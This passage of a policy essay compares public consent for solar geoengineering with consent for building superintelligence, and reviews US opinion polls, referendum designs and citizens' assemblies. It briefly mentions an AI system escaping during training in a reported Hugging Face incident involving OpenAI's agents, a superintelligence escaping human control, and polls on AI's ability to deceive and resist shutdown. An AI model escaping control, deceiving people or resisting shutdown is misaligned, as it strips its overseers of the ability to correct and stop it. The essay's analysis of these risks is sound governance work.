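Make Sunsets, a two-person American start-up backed by venture capital, sells "cooling credits" to customers who want to pay for a cooler planet. In April 2022 it launched two weather balloons containing sulphur dioxide from Mexico's Baja California peninsula without asking anyone's permission. Its co-founder, Luke Iseman, said the company was partly about science and partly about provocation, according to Newshub's *Geoengineering* (2022).

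The launches became widely known in December, and on 13 January 2023 the Mexican government announced that it would prohibit such experiments. The government complained, in a statement from the national science council (Conacyt, *La experimentación con geoingeniería solar no será permitida en México*, 2023), that Make Sunsets had given no notice and had no consent from the government or nearby communities. The company did not know the results of its experiment, because it had neither monitored the balloons nor recovered them. Days later it said it would "cease operations in Mexico (if there were any)", according to E&E News' *Startup halts geoengineering operation in Mexico*. It had intended to launch at least three more balloons that month.

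The company then moved to the United States. The American Academy of Arts and Sciences' *Solar Radiation Modification (SRM) Primer* describes launches in Nevada and California, and some as recent as February 2026. In April 2025 the EPA demanded information, and Make Sunsets reported that it had released about 0.1 tons of sulphur dioxide. That is one 200-millionth of what Pinatubo released, too little to measurably affect the climate. According to the EPA's *Government Action* page, last updated in July 2025, the agency was still working out whether it could stop the launches or would need new powers from Congress.

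American law requires anyone who plans to modify the weather to report it at least ten days beforehand. The agency that receives the reports keeps a public record but does not regulate the activity. California's AI law has a similar gap. It requires developers to publish their safety frameworks but gives the state no way to refuse a model.

Mexico responded about nine months after the first launches. The quantities were so small that the delay did no harm, but a government that took nine months to notice a dangerous AI system might be too late.

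### Stardust and its future customers

Stardust, an American-Israeli company that has raised $75 million since 2023, wants to supply solar geoengineering technology to governments. *A closely guarded plan to cool Earth is revealed* (Hiar, 2026) reports that the company would use tiny specks of silica and aims to make billions of dollars. Unlike Make Sunsets, Stardust says the decision to use its technology is not its own. Its chief executive, Yanai Yedvab, says in SRM360's *Stardust Publishes New Details on Its Climate Cooling Plans* that the company wants to help governments decide "whether, when, and how" to deploy the technology.

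It is less clear how many governments would have to agree. In October 2025, Heatmap's *Stardust Solutions, a Geoengineering Startup, Raises $60 Million* gave the condition as authorization by "global governments". In April 2026, Hiar's *Solar geoengineering startup sets its own rules* gave it as a decision by "a national government" that the technology was safe and necessary. Yedvab told DW that Stardust would work only with governments that have adequate regulation.

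Yahav and his three co-authors, all but one of whom work for Stardust, expect that states would most plausibly authorize, finance and oversee any programme together. That prediction does not commit Stardust to refusing a single government as a buyer. If one government's approval were enough, Stardust could sell to the United States, and about 96% of the people affected would have had no part in the decision. The paper also describes deployment as premature. On 3 December 2026, the same four wrote in *Decision-Making on Sunlight Reflection Technology Needs Measurement* that the world has not yet decided whether to use the technology.

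Stardust published its guiding principles in April, and critics object that it wrote them itself. Shuchi Talati, who founded the non-profit Alliance for Just Deliberation on Solar Geoengineering, told SRM360 that writing standards after years of secrecy doesn't create legitimacy retroactively. The alliance's *The Danger of Performed Governance in SRM* adds that the company had already conducted outdoor activity without consulting the public. Stardust (2026) said in an email announcing the principles that it was publishing them so that people could hold it accountable, but an outsider who found a breach could do little more than complain.

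The safety frameworks of AI companies have the same weakness. Stardust has at least accepted that a public body must approve the use of its product, but the frameworks from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind require no such approval. Stardust gives up less by accepting this than an AI company would, because governments are its only likely customers.

### The 2010 biodiversity decision

Mexico's statement relied partly on an October 2010 decision by the parties to the Convention on Biological Diversity, a UN treaty on protecting nature. The parties agreed that no geoengineering that may affect biodiversity should take place until there is an adequate scientific basis to justify it and governments have properly considered its environmental, social, economic and cultural effects. This applies while the world has no effective system for regulating geoengineering. They made an exception for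 small-scale research in a controlled setting, if scientists need the data and assess the possible effects beforehand.

The Mexican government and many campaigners call this a moratorium that is still in force. But the decision's opening only "invites" governments to consider the guidance, in line with their own circumstances and priorities. Decisions of this kind do not normally bind states in law, this one has no penalties, and the United States never ratified the treaty. Mexico's own position was uncertain, since the same statement says that no international agreement addresses or supervises solar geoengineering. Avila's *Geoingenieria Climatica*, a set of slides by a Mexican official, similarly describes the treaty as possibly applicable but not directly linked to geoengineering. The decision also defines geoengineering as large-scale, so it probably did not cover Make Sunsets' balloons.

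Even so, in a 2010 decision, nearly every government accepted that large-scale geoengineering should wait until certain conditions are met, though the decision does not name anyone to judge when they have been. Governments have agreed to nothing similar for superintelligence. The October 2025 Statement on Superintelligence proposes a comparable default but also requires public buy-in, which the 2010 decision does not.

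### Whether the technology can be democratic

The philosopher Pak-Hang Wong observed in 2016 that calls for consent to geoengineering usually assume consent must be explicit. He distinguishes explicit consent from implied and hypothetical consent.

All three kinds of consent are hard to apply here. The Saami Council refused explicitly, but it could speak only for the people it represents. People tolerate tens of millions of tons of sulphur dioxide a year from power stations, ships and factories, but as a by-product of things they want. Make Sunsets might have claimed this as implied consent, but it doesn't follow that people accept a deliberate attempt to change the climate. Hypothetical consent is hard to apply because countries would want different things. In an example from Yahav and colleagues, a tropical state worried about its monsoon would prefer a different pattern of cooling from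 an Arctic state worried about thawing permafrost.

In 2013 the sociologist Bronislaw Szerszynski and colleagues argued that solar geoengineering is incompatible with democracy. They expected its uneven and uncertain effects to cause conflicts that existing institutions would struggle to handle. Because the technology would act on the whole planet at once, they thought it would need central and autocratic control. People would also support it for different and changing reasons, so a programme approved for one purpose might end up serving another. They also expected economic interests to shape how it was used.

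Joshua Horton and colleagues, including Keith of SCoPEx, replied in 2018 that technologies have no fixed political character. They argued that democratic institutions are resilient enough to manage solar geoengineering, and that the technology need not concentrate power or give experts too much control. They also denied that people have a basic democratic right to opt out of collective decisions. But they did not claim that solar geoengineering would be used democratically in practice, or even that this was likely.

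Horton and colleagues are right, at least within one country, that democracy doesn't require letting people opt out. A voter can't opt out of her central bank's interest rate, and hardly anyone thinks this makes central banks incompatible with democracy. But she can vote for a government that would change the bank's instructions. A woman in Bangladesh has no such vote on an American cooling programme, and showing that nobody has a right to opt out doesn't answer her complaint that she has no say.

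The cases give each side some support. A Swedish state company and a Harvard committee listened to a small minority and called off a prestigious project's first flight, which suggests that institutions can cope, although one balloon flight is a mild test. But Szerszynski and colleagues predicted commercial pressure ten years before Stardust began raising money from investors. The field's discussions are also not very open. Heatmap's *Geoengineering’s Closed-Door Coming-Out Party in Iceland* (2026) reports that more than 250 people attended a summit on deliberate climate intervention in Reykjavik in October 2026, and describes a field deeply divided over money, governance and deployment.

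### How far the comparison with AI goes

Objectors could stop the 2021 SCoPEx flight because it was small, visible and dependent on other people's cooperation, while Make Sunsets carried on in Mexico until the government acted. Frontier developers are closer to Make Sunsets' position, but they have far more money and work largely out of sight, since a training run looks much like any other heavy use of a data centre. The closest equivalent to the Swedish launch site may be the data centre, which needs land and a lot of electricity. A community can refuse to host one, but the company can then build elsewhere, just as Make Sunsets moved to Nevada.

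Permission for geoengineering would be easier to enforce and to withdraw than permission for advanced AI. Yahav and colleagues propose putting chemical signatures in the particles, so that any state could sample the stratosphere and find out whose they were. Stardust would benefit if governments required these signatures, because they depend on manufactured particles like the company's own, but the idea is still useful. The cooling would also need fresh particles for decades, and it would disappear within one to three years if governments stopped the programme. Because the sudden warming could be very harmful, they would have to wind the programme down slowly, but they could still withdraw permission. Withdrawing a company's permission to build AI might not stop a superintelligence that had already escaped human control, because it might not need any further help from the company.

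A promise like Stardust's, to wait for governments before deployment, would also be less useful in AI. Particles in a laboratory don't cool the planet, so developers don't need permission until someone wants to release them in quantity. An AI system might escape during training or testing, as OpenAI's agents did on a small scale in the Hugging Face incident. AI developers would therefore need permission before they began the most dangerous training.

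Countries have less reason to race to cool the planet than to build superintelligence. The first state to build superintelligence may hope to gain a lasting advantage over everyone else, while a state that cools the planet cools it for its rivals too. Yahav and colleagues quote Horton's view that geoengineering follows a "logic of multilateralism".

AI is also already in commercial use, whereas nobody yet depends on Stardust's particles, so a government that refused them would take away only a possible future benefit. Huge numbers of people use AI models, and their payments help fund more capable ones. A government that tried to forbid the next generation of models would face opposition from customers, employees and investors. It could reduce that opposition by leaving existing models on sale, but the companies would then keep much of the money and expertise they need to build the next ones.

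## Opinion polls as evidence of consent or refusal

Most Americans tell pollsters that AI is moving too fast, though people who use it might resist a ban on the next generation of models. Some campaigners treat such poll answers as a refusal. *Prominent Scientists, Faith Leaders, Policymakers and Artists Call for a Prohibition* (Hardin, 2026), a press release from the Future of Life Institute, quotes the institute's executive director, Anthony Aguirre, complaining that AI developers had not asked humanity for permission. "We did," he said, "and they think it's unacceptable." The institute had polled 2,000 adults in the United States, so its results don't cover people in other countries.

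### A poll on superhuman AI

The institute released its poll in October 2025 alongside the Statement on Superintelligence, which it also organized. *Opinions on Advanced AI Development* (2025), by the polling firm Bryson Gillette, describes an online survey that ran from 29 September to 5 October 2025. Participants read that "Superhuman AI" refers to systems that significantly exceed the best human performance at virtually all cognitive tasks, that supporters expect enormous benefits, and that critics warn of extreme risks.

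The pollsters asked how companies should develop such systems, if at all. They classed 64% of adults as "not bought in", 16% as "bought in" and 16% as ambiguous. According to Transformer's *Meghan Markle, Steve Bannon and Pope’s AI advisor call for superintelligence ban*, the 64% consists of 30% who think nobody should ever develop superhuman AI and 34% who would allow it after confirmation that it can be controlled and made safe. If developers met that condition, the second group might join the people already bought in. Together they would make up half of all adults, or about two-thirds with the ambiguous group. So the poll is good evidence that most Americans reject superintelligence under present conditions, but not that most would reject it permanently.

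Max Tegmark, the institute's president, went further and said that 95% of Americans don't want a race to superintelligence. He apparently counted everyone except the 5% who want companies to build it as quickly as possible, so his 95% includes the about 11% who would let companies build it through normal business processes, as well as everyone who was unsure or gave an ambiguous answer.

Some participants also seem to have misread the questions. The pollsters listed possible dangers of superhuman AI and asked whether each was a good or bad reason not to develop it. Two-thirds called the potential extinction of humanity a good reason, but 23% called it a bad one. Some of the 23% may have thought extinction was too unlikely to matter. Others probably chose "very bad" because they were rating extinction itself rather than the reason.

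The Future of Life Institute points out that people who knew more about AI wanted tighter safeguards. Bryson Gillette tested whether participants knew which of 16 things AI can already do. Among those with high scores, 72% were not bought in to superhuman AI, compared with 49% of those with low scores. However, the test included AI's ability to deceive people and resist its own shutdown, so people who already worried about AI would tend to score higher. The pattern reverses when people rate their own knowledge. Of those bought in, 36% called their knowledge advanced or expert, while 55% of those not bought in said they had only a basic understanding or none. It is therefore hard to predict what Americans would think of superintelligence if they learned more about it.

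### Pace and survival

Polling organizations that are not supporting a campaign have mostly asked about AI in general. *Most adults think AI is developing too fast* (Labow, 2026) reports a poll of 2,140 US adults conducted from 24 to 28 September 2026 by the Associated Press and NORC, a research organization at the University of Chicago. 64% said that AI in the United States was developing too fast, and 8% said too slowly. Majorities of both Democrats (76%) and Republicans (54%) chose "too fast". *Most Americans think artificial intelligence is developing too fast* (Ortutay and Sanders, 2026) adds that about eight in ten think it is extremely or very important for the government to keep AI under human control.

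In the same month, Quinnipiac University asked Americans, "How concerned are you that future AI systems could potentially threaten human survival?" *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (Quinnipiac University Poll, 2026) reports that 38% were very concerned, 35% were somewhat concerned, and 25% had little or no concern. But 52% worried more about people using AI to harm humanity, while 33% worried more about AI agents acting by themselves. The 73% who expressed concern therefore include many people whose main fear is misuse rather than a superintelligence escaping human control.

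People can also be concerned about a risk and still accept it, as a patient does who is very worried about an operation but signs the consent form. To find out whether people refuse the risk from AI, pollsters would have to ask what chance of extinction they would accept, and in return for what benefits. The Quinnipiac question mentions neither a probability nor a benefit, so someone could be "somewhat concerned" about a one-in-a-thousand chance and still think it well worth taking.

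*No matter how you ask, more Americans are negative than positive* (Roser, 2026) compares five US surveys that asked about AI in different ways. All five found more negative views than positive ones. In Pew Research Center's survey, for example, 52% were more concerned than excited, 9% more excited than concerned, and 37% chose the middle answer. The concerned outnumbered the excited by about two to one when Pew first asked in 2021, and the ratio is now more than five to one.

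Roser included only surveys that recruited people at random. He left out polls that anyone can sign up for, because their results can be badly wrong. One such poll found that 20% of Americans under 30 agreed that the Holocaust was a myth, but when Pew put the same question to a randomly recruited panel, it found 3%. Bryson Gillette says it selected its participants at random, but doesn't explain how people joined the panel it used. So its figures deserve somewhat less trust than those from AP-NORC or Quinnipiac, even though its question about superhuman AI is much closer to what we want to know.

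### How wording changes the answers

Two polls a year apart show how much the form of a question can matter. According to the Future of Life Institute's *The U.S. Public Wants Regulation (or Prohibition) of Expert‑Level and Superhuman AI* (2025), 64% of adults support an "immediate pause" on advanced AI until it is proven safe. In September 2026, Quinnipiac offered four options for what AI companies should do, and 30% of respondents said companies should stop developing powerful systems until their safety can be evaluated, while 47% said companies should slow down. Another poll that month, reported in CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?*, also found that Americans want to slow AI development but not stop it.

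Americans had probably not become less worried in the meantime. Quinnipiac's pause was also milder, because companies might evaluate a system in months but never prove it safe. It got less than half as much support, though one would expect a milder pause to be more popular.

The most likely explanation is that Bryson Gillette let people support or oppose each policy separately, and many supported several. In its survey, 73% supported "slow, heavily regulated" development, so at least 37% must have supported both that and a pause. Among participants who work on AI, 52% supported unrestricted development and at least as many supported heavy regulation, so some must have supported both. Quinnipiac made people choose between policies, and many who would accept a pause seem to prefer slower development.

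Offering a "not sure" answer also changes the results. In Pew Research Center's *Roughly two-thirds of Americans say AI is advancing too quickly* (2026), 16% chose it. A smaller share than in the AP-NORC poll said the pace was about right or too slow, but almost exactly the same share said it was too fast. Perhaps people without a view tend to say that things are about right if they have to answer.

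| Poll | Choice offered to US adults | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Future of Life Institute, autumn 2025 | Support or oppose an immediate pause until advanced AI is proven safe | 64% support |
| Quinnipiac University Poll, September 2026 | One of four options for AI companies | 30% stop until safety can be evaluated, 47% slow down |
| Pew Research Center, February 2026 | Too quickly, about right, too slowly, or not sure | 63%, 19%, 2%, 16% |
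| AP-NORC, September 2026 | Too fast, about right, or too slow | 64%, 27%, 8% |

Polls also word their questions about survival differently. YouGov's *Liberals are increasingly likely to worry about AI ending humanity* reports that 61% of liberals and 44% of conservatives are concerned about AI causing the end of humanity. Even the liberals' figure is well below Quinnipiac's 73% for all adults. Quinnipiac's phrase "could potentially threaten" is easier to agree with, because something can threaten human survival without ending it. The Express Tribune's *Majority of Americans see risk AI could destroy humanity* (2026) reports a poll with a third wording, in which about two-thirds of respondents saw at least a moderate risk.

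Polls seem to be more reliable evidence that Americans want AI development to slow down than that they want it to stop. *AI policy insights from the AIMS survey* cites an earlier poll in which 72% of Americans wanted to slow AI development and 8% wanted to speed it up. When the pollsters added more detail to the question, support for speeding up rose to 15%, but support for slowing down stayed at 72%. Polls consistently find that most Americans want slower development, but the share who want it to stop has ranged from 30% to 64%. A campaigner who says that Americans demand a pause has therefore chosen the question that best supports that claim.

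### What a poll can prove

Polls can count most strongly against the claim that people have implicitly consented, because that is a claim about what people think, and their answers can contradict it. A man may assume that his neighbours don't mind his bonfires because nobody has complained, but he can't keep assuming it once most of them say, when asked, that they do mind. Even a minority, such as the 30% of Americans who want nobody ever to build superhuman AI, would be enough to refute the claim that everyone accepts it.

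Majority support would prove much less than majority opposition. Suppose a future poll of 2,000 people found 80% in favour of building superintelligence. At most, 1,600 people would have accepted the risk for themselves. The other 400 would not have accepted it, and nobody would have asked the rest of the country. Even the 1,600 would probably have answered in a few minutes, with no reason to think that a company would treat their answers as permission to endanger their lives.

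If we treat AI risk like medical risk, an uninformed "yes" counts for very little, but an uninformed "no" still counts for something. A patient who agrees to treatment without understanding the danger has not given informed consent, but a competent patient who refuses without reading the leaflet has still refused. Many Americans say they know little about AI. In a March 2026 poll, 53% said they knew "just some" or "hardly anything" about it, a slightly larger share than a year earlier (Quinnipiac University Poll, 2026).

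But this asymmetry is much weaker for authorization, where one decision covers everyone, than for consent, where each person's refusal protects her own body. An uninformed majority could block a safe system that would have saved millions of lives, or allow a dangerous one. A parliament deciding whether to allow superintelligence should therefore want to know how well people understood the question, whichever way they answered.

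A poll also doesn't bind the companies or Congress. Majority opposition refutes one of the developers' arguments, but it gives nobody new power to stop them. A government already has the authority to restrain its own companies, and a poll gives it a reason to use it.

Americans' views on AI are also becoming tied to their politics, which makes them harder to interpret. In 2023, YouGov found that 42% of liberals and 45% of conservatives were concerned that AI might end humanity. The gap is now 17 points, entirely because liberals have become more worried. In late spring, YouGov (2026) found that 71% of Democrats and 66% of Republicans thought AI was moving too fast. AP-NORC found a 22-point gap in September, although the two polls used different methods. President Trump had by then opposed slowing AI down, and some Republicans may have followed him. If a later president embraced superintelligence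 and his party's voters came to support it for that reason, their support would be poor evidence of the public buy-in that the Statement on Superintelligence requires.

### People who use AI and want it to slow down

The best evidence against these polls is people's use of AI. NORC's *AI Adoption Report* (2026) finds that between April and November 2025, the share of US adults who used AI every day for personal activities rose from 14% to 21%, and the share who never used it for them fell from 51% to 38%. Pew Research Center's *Americans and AI 2026* (2026) finds that about one in four adults use chatbots daily. People who use AI give up time, privacy and sometimes money, whereas telling a pollster that AI is moving too fast requires no sacrifice. Economists often trust behaviour over survey answers for this reason.

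But most users of today's AI tools do not seem to support building superintelligence, and if they don't, their use of the tools is not evidence that people accept it. In Bryson Gillette's survey, only 27% of the people who were not bought in to superhuman AI had never used AI tools, so most of them were users. Only 39% of people who used AI daily supported unrestricted development, even though they could have supported it alongside every other policy on the list.

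Still, people who use AI view it more favourably than others do. In the same survey, 42% of people who were bought in to superhuman AI used AI tools daily. An international survey by Gallup and Microsoft also found that frequent users were generally more positive about AI and trusted it more. *Americans Fear AI Will Make the World Worse, Love It Anyway* (Gault, 2026) quotes a Gallup scientist who says nobody knows which comes first. Using AI may make people more comfortable with it, or people who already trust it may be more willing to use it.

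Opposition has not faded in the United States so far as more people have tried AI tools, though it still might if use does reassure them. Use grew quickly between 2025 and 2026, while the share of Americans who expected AI to reduce the number of jobs rose from 56% to 70%, according to the Quinnipiac University Poll (2026). Even if people did become more comfortable, they would have learned that today's chatbots are useful and fairly safe, but little about whether anyone could control a system more capable than every human expert.

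People can also value AI and want it to slow down. YouGov's *Many Americans expect big benefits from AI but concerns are rising quickly* (2026) describes both attitudes in its title. In Bryson Gillette's survey, 58% considered ending disease, ageing and death a good reason to develop superhuman AI. Bostrom's case for an early launch would therefore probably appeal to many Americans, but most evidently did not drop their conditions for the sake of these benefits.

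### How much voters care

A sceptic can also discount the polls because few people seem to vote on AI. *The public wants a say in AI development* (Gold, 2026) reports a September survey of 1,502 registered voters. Democrats and Republicans agreed that the American public, rather than Silicon Valley billionaires, should decide the future of AI. But when voters said which of 13 issues they cared about, AI came last. The survey was for a new organization founded by Alex Bores, a former congressional candidate whom the AI industry had spent heavily to defeat. He presumably wanted AI to rank higher, which makes its last place more believable. The agreement about who should decide is weaker evidence, because a choice between the public and billionaires has an obvious popular answer.

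Because people give the issue low priority, these polls are a poor guide to elections. The low priority also suggests that some of the opposition is mild and might weaken if people heard what they would lose from a delay. But it is weak evidence that people accept the risk. Tenants may care more about rent than fire safety, and vote for their residents' committee accordingly, without agreeing to let the landlord remove the fire escape.

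Voters may also rank AI low because they see little chance of changing anything. In the AP-NORC poll, 23% trusted the Democrats more to handle AI, 21% trusted the Republicans more, and 39% said neither party could do a good job. Someone who trusts neither party on AI has no obvious way to vote for slower development, even if she strongly wants it.

### Whom people want to decide

In *Implications for Governance in Public Perceptions of Societal-scale AI Risks*, Gruetzemacher, Pilditch and colleagues (2024) asked 400 registered US voters and 120 AI experts, "In your opinion, who should manage risks from advanced AI?" More than half of each group chose a single answer that combined international treaties, intergovernmental organizations and non-governmental organizations. About 26% of voters and 15% of experts chose technology companies. The experts' answers are weak evidence of what their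 profession thinks, because only 1.5% of the 8,000 experts contacted took part.

Bryson Gillette found similar preferences a year later. Respondents most often wanted international scientific organizations, national regulators and independent scientific organizations to decide whether and how to develop superhuman AI, with technology companies fourth. People who scored low on the knowledge test put the companies first.

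These results matter for legitimacy because the companies now make the decision and most Americans would give it to someone else. In Quinnipiac's September poll, 74% had little or no trust in the leaders of AI companies. Americans agree much less on who should decide instead. Some favour scientists, while others favour regulators, international bodies or the public itself. Their first choice in Bryson Gillette's survey was an international scientific organization with the power to decide, but no such organization exists.

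Popularity is not enough to make a body legitimate, and an unpopular body can still be legitimate. Many courts and tax offices are unpopular, for example, but they have a legal mandate to make their decisions. AI companies have no mandate from the public to decide how much risk everyone should bear, so public distrust weakens their claim to authority more than it weakens that of a court or tax office.

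### The other 96%

All the polls described so far come from the United States, except the Gallup and Microsoft survey. The United States has about 4% of the world's population, so if 64% of Americans refuse the risk from superintelligence, they make up about 2.6% of humanity. The worldwide share who refuse it could be anything from 3% to 99%, depending on what everyone else thinks. Aguirre's claim that humanity finds the companies' plans unacceptable therefore goes far beyond his evidence. An American government would make a similar mistake if it accepted the risk on the world's behalf.

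People in other countries seem to feel differently about AI. The Gallup and Microsoft survey covers 37 countries so far, and positive feelings outweighed negative ones in 34 of them, according to Chalfant (2026) in *Adults worldwide feel more positive on AI, poll finds*. The exceptions were the United States, Egypt and Palestine. Gault reports that worry was also high in Canada, the Netherlands and the United Kingdom. Gallup calls this pattern the "Paradox of the Worried West", because many of the most worried countries are rich and have many AI users.

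It would be just as wrong to treat these answers as the world's consent. Gallup asked people how they feel about AI, how often they use it, whether they have heard of it, what effect they expect it to have, and whether they trust it to give accurate information. A student in Lagos may love a chatbot that explains algebra and have no opinion about superintelligence. There is very little good evidence of what people in China, India and Africa think about superintelligence. Even in the United States, the Future of Life Institute believed in 2025 that its poll was the first large public one on the subject.

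Pollsters could fill much of this gap quite cheaply. The margin of error of a random sample depends on the number of people in it, and hardly at all on the size of the population. With 2,000 participants it is about 2.2 percentage points, whether they come from one country or the whole world. So the difficulty of getting eight billion people's consent doesn't excuse a developer from finding out what they think. Gallup plans to extend its survey to 140 countries, and could add a question about superintelligence.

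The harder problem is that many participants would be hearing of superintelligence for the first time. In the median country Gallup surveyed, about one adult in five did not know that AI tools exist. Pollsters would have to explain in one paragraph what superintelligence is, the case for building it, and the chance that it kills everyone. Small changes to that paragraph might well change which answer gets a majority.

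## Proposals and trials of referendums and citizens' assemblies

Some people want the public to decide about superintelligence more formally than through polls, which are quick and non-binding. They propose either a referendum or a citizens' assembly, where randomly chosen people study the question for weeks. The best-known demand for public agreement is the Future of Life Institute's Statement on Superintelligence of October 2025. Its signatories want governments to ban superintelligence until scientists broadly agree that developers can build it safely and keep it under control, and until there is "strong public buy-in".

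The signatories Hardin lists range from Steve Bannon to Susan Rice, who was President Obama's national security adviser. They also include Frank Wilczek, the physicist whose 1999 reply to a worried reader helped start the collider dispute. The text had to be short for all of these people to sign it, and it leaves out most of what a law would need.

The Statement doesn't specify who counts as a scientist, how many of them must agree to make a consensus, or who would announce it. Staff at frontier developers know the systems best but would also gain most from a favourable verdict, so including or excluding them would be awkward. Public buy-in is even vaguer, since it could mean a poll, an election result or a referendum, in one country or in all of them, and the Statement gives no figure for "strong". *The perpetual technological cage*, written by a signatory, calls for a global consensus because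 otherwise everyone would share the risks of superintelligence but not the benefits, whereas another signatory could have only American voters in mind.

The computer scientist Stuart Russell, who signed the Statement, describes it as a demand for adequate safety measures rather than a ban in the usual sense. This description fits the Statement's scientific condition but leaves out its public one. If every expert agreed that a system was safe but most people still didn't want it, the prohibition would stay. People might refuse because they feared for their jobs or disliked the idea of machines running the world, and no safety test could resolve those objections.

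### A world referendum

A referendum is the most direct way to find out whether the public accepts the risk. The petition *We Did Not Consent* asks for citizen juries and "referendum-style processes" on whether and how to pursue AGI. Some contributors to AI safety forums want a worldwide vote before anyone creates superintelligent agents, and Häggström's demand for the consent of a solid majority of humanity seems to imply a similar vote. No government appears to have proposed one.

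The website *Should we build ASI* shows what a global ballot might look like. Visitors imagine that experts know how to build superintelligence, with a 90% chance of utopia and a 10% chance of human extinction. In this scenario, developers may build it only if most people in the world vote yes. The question is clear only because the website stipulates the odds. On a real ballot, someone would have to choose which risk of extinction to print, and choosing 1%, 10% or 50% would probably decide the result.

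Small changes of wording matter too. Before Britain's 2016 referendum on leaving the European Union, the Electoral Commission replaced a yes-or-no question with a choice between "remain" and "leave", because it thought the original might favour one side. Voters chose to leave without deciding what should replace membership, and politicians argued about that for years. A bare "yes" to superintelligence would leave even more undecided, including who may build it and with what safeguards. It might be better to ask people for the highest risk of extinction they would accept, and have inspectors judge whether a project's risk was below that limit. The inspectors would need a way to measure the risk, which nobody has yet.

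The boundary problem, deciding who should get a vote, is minor here because superintelligence would affect everyone alive. The world has roughly 5.8 billion adults, about six times India's electorate, which took six weeks to vote in 2024. A world vote would therefore be slow and expensive but not obviously impossible.

Deciding how to count the votes is harder. If the same share of people voted in every country, the ten most populous countries would cast about 57% of the votes, while the 129 smallest UN members would cast at most a tenth.

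| How people vote | Share of all votes in favour | Countries in favour |
|---|---|---|
| 70% yes in the ten largest countries, 40% yes in the other 183 | 57% | 10 of 193 |
| 60% yes in the 129 smallest countries, 40% yes in the other 64 | 42% | 129 of 193 |

In the first case, counting one vote per person permits superintelligence, while counting one vote per country forbids it by a huge margin. In the second, the results are reversed. Real votes can split this way too. In November 2020, 50.7% of Swiss voters supported making companies liable for human rights abuses abroad, but most cantons rejected the proposal. It failed because Switzerland requires both majorities to change its constitution. A world vote with that rule would forbid superintelligence in both rows of the table.

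One vote per person is easier to defend for a danger that threatens each person equally. Forethought's *AGI and World Government* rejects both one vote per person and one vote per country for a multilateral AI project, and recommends giving the countries in a democratic coalition fixed shares of the votes. Fixed shares may suit a project whose members have to bargain over money and chips, but they are a worse way to accept a risk for humanity than either of the rejected rules, because people outside the coalition would have no votes.

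A simple majority also seems too low for an irreversible step, but a higher threshold can block a proposal that most voters support. In 2005, 57.7% of voters in British Columbia supported a new electoral system designed by a citizens' assembly, but it failed because the government required 60%. Turnout can matter even more. Facebook once let its users vote on some of its policies, and Frazier (2026), in *Earning a Social License for Transformative AI*, blames low turnout for the experiment's failure. In the last vote, in December 2012, about 88% of participants opposed the company's proposed changes, which included abolishing the votes. But fewer than one user in a thousand voted, and Facebook had promised to follow the result only if 30% did, so it went ahead with the changes.

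Many governments would not hold a free vote. Suppose those that refuse rule 40% of humanity. If two-thirds of all people must say yes, these governments have a veto, because even unanimous support everywhere else falls short. If two-thirds of the votes cast is enough, two-thirds of the other 60%, or 40% of humanity, can accept the risk for everyone, including people whose rulers kept them from voting. Counting a missing vote as a refusal fits consent better, though it would let a dictator block a cure that his people want. A government might also stage a vote and report that 99% agreed, so somebody would have to decide which results to believe.

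In *The AI Democracy Dilemma* (January 2026), the political scientist David Altman describes how campaigners already use AI to draft ballot initiatives, gather signatures and persuade voters. In a referendum on superintelligence, the companies with the most to gain would also own the chatbots that many voters would ask for advice. Election law has hardly begun to address this, and equal spending limits wouldn't solve it.

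Approval of one AI system would not cover a more capable one built two years later, so each major step would need its own vote. But repeated votes favour supporters of a dangerous system, who need to win only once. If voters have a 10% chance of approving a dangerous system by mistake each time, and the votes are independent, the chance of at least one approval in seven votes is 1 − 0.9<sup>7</sup>, or 52%. Public opinion can also change between votes. Support for changing British Columbia's electoral system fell to 39% in a second referendum in 2009, while Ireland rejected the EU's Lisbon Treaty in 2008 and accepted it 16 months later. Requiring two approvals in a row, a few years apart, would cut the chance of a mistaken permission from 10% to 1% for each pair of votes, if the two mistakes were unrelated, but it would also delay a safe system by those years.

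### Landemore's three tiers

Hélène Landemore, a political theorist at Yale, has argued for several years for citizens' assemblies, in which people chosen by lot hear evidence, deliberate and make recommendations. *Why picking citizens at random could be the best way to govern* (Landemore, Sorota and Tang, 2023) argued for using them on AI. In early 2024 she backed plans for a permanent global assembly that would work on climate and AI. By August 2026 she thought there might not be time for the process she preferred, and her *How To Give Everyday People A Say In AI Governance* proposed three tiers that run at different speeds.

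The fastest tier of Landemore's proposal is a worldwide consultation through chatbots, since ChatGPT, Gemini and Meta AI each have roughly a billion monthly users. The models would ask people what they want AI to do for them, what it should never be allowed to do, and who should govern it. They would turn the answers into a draft global constitution for AI within months. In the second tier, people would discuss and correct the draft online, with AI facilitators. The slowest tier would be local and national assemblies in every region, with referendums where possible, leading to a global assembly that could ratify, amend or replace the earlier texts. Landemore wants the UN to convene the global assembly so that the companies do not end up controlling the process.

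This design is attractive because there will at least be a draft if time runs out. But Landemore acknowledges that chatbot users are not a representative sample of humanity. She also cites an investigation by *The Economist*, which compared 25 leading models with a survey of values in 88 countries and found that the models' answers were often more extreme than the average respondent's. A model that summarizes the world's opinions might therefore distort them. Weinberg (2026), of the Carnegie Endowment, doubts that democratic institutions currently have the capacity to govern deliberation that relies on AI.

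She answers the worry about exclusion by noting that men wrote most early democratic constitutions without women, and that later generations corrected this without discarding the constitutions. This is a good answer for many questions about AI, but not for extinction, because people who were left out at first must be alive to correct the exclusion.

No court would enforce the finished constitution. Landemore compares it to the Universal Declaration of Human Rights, which governments often violate but which has gained influence over decades. The consultation would not directly ask everyone whether to build superintelligence, although somebody could answer her three questions by saying that AI should never be smarter than people.

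### An assembly to set the pace

In *Let The People Set The Pace Of Frontier AI*, Landemore and Tang (2026) call for a citizens' assembly to help slow the race to develop frontier AI. The assembly would represent humanity's diversity and be independent of governments and frontier developers. Audrey Tang was Taiwan's first digital minister.

Landemore and Tang's argument starts from the view that the AI race is closer to a stag hunt than to the prisoner's dilemma people often describe, in which each side does better by racing whatever the other does. In a stag hunt, which comes from a story by Rousseau, hunters can catch a stag together, but it escapes if one of them runs off after a hare. Every hunter would rather have a share of the stag, and goes after the hare only if he stops trusting the others.

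Suppose a country values a shared slowdown at 10, slowing down alone at 0, and racing at 6 whatever its rival does. It should slow down only if it is more than 60% sure that its rival will too, because a 60% chance of 10 is worth 6. Better information about the rival can provide that confidence without a world government. But if the country values racing at 12 when its rival slows down, racing is better in every case, and reassurance about the rival won't change that. Landemore and Tang believe that a lead which might ruin everyone, including the leader, is worth less than a shared slowdown. A president who puts the risk of ruin at 20% may agree with them, but one who puts it at 0.1% and expects the winner to dominate the century probably won't.

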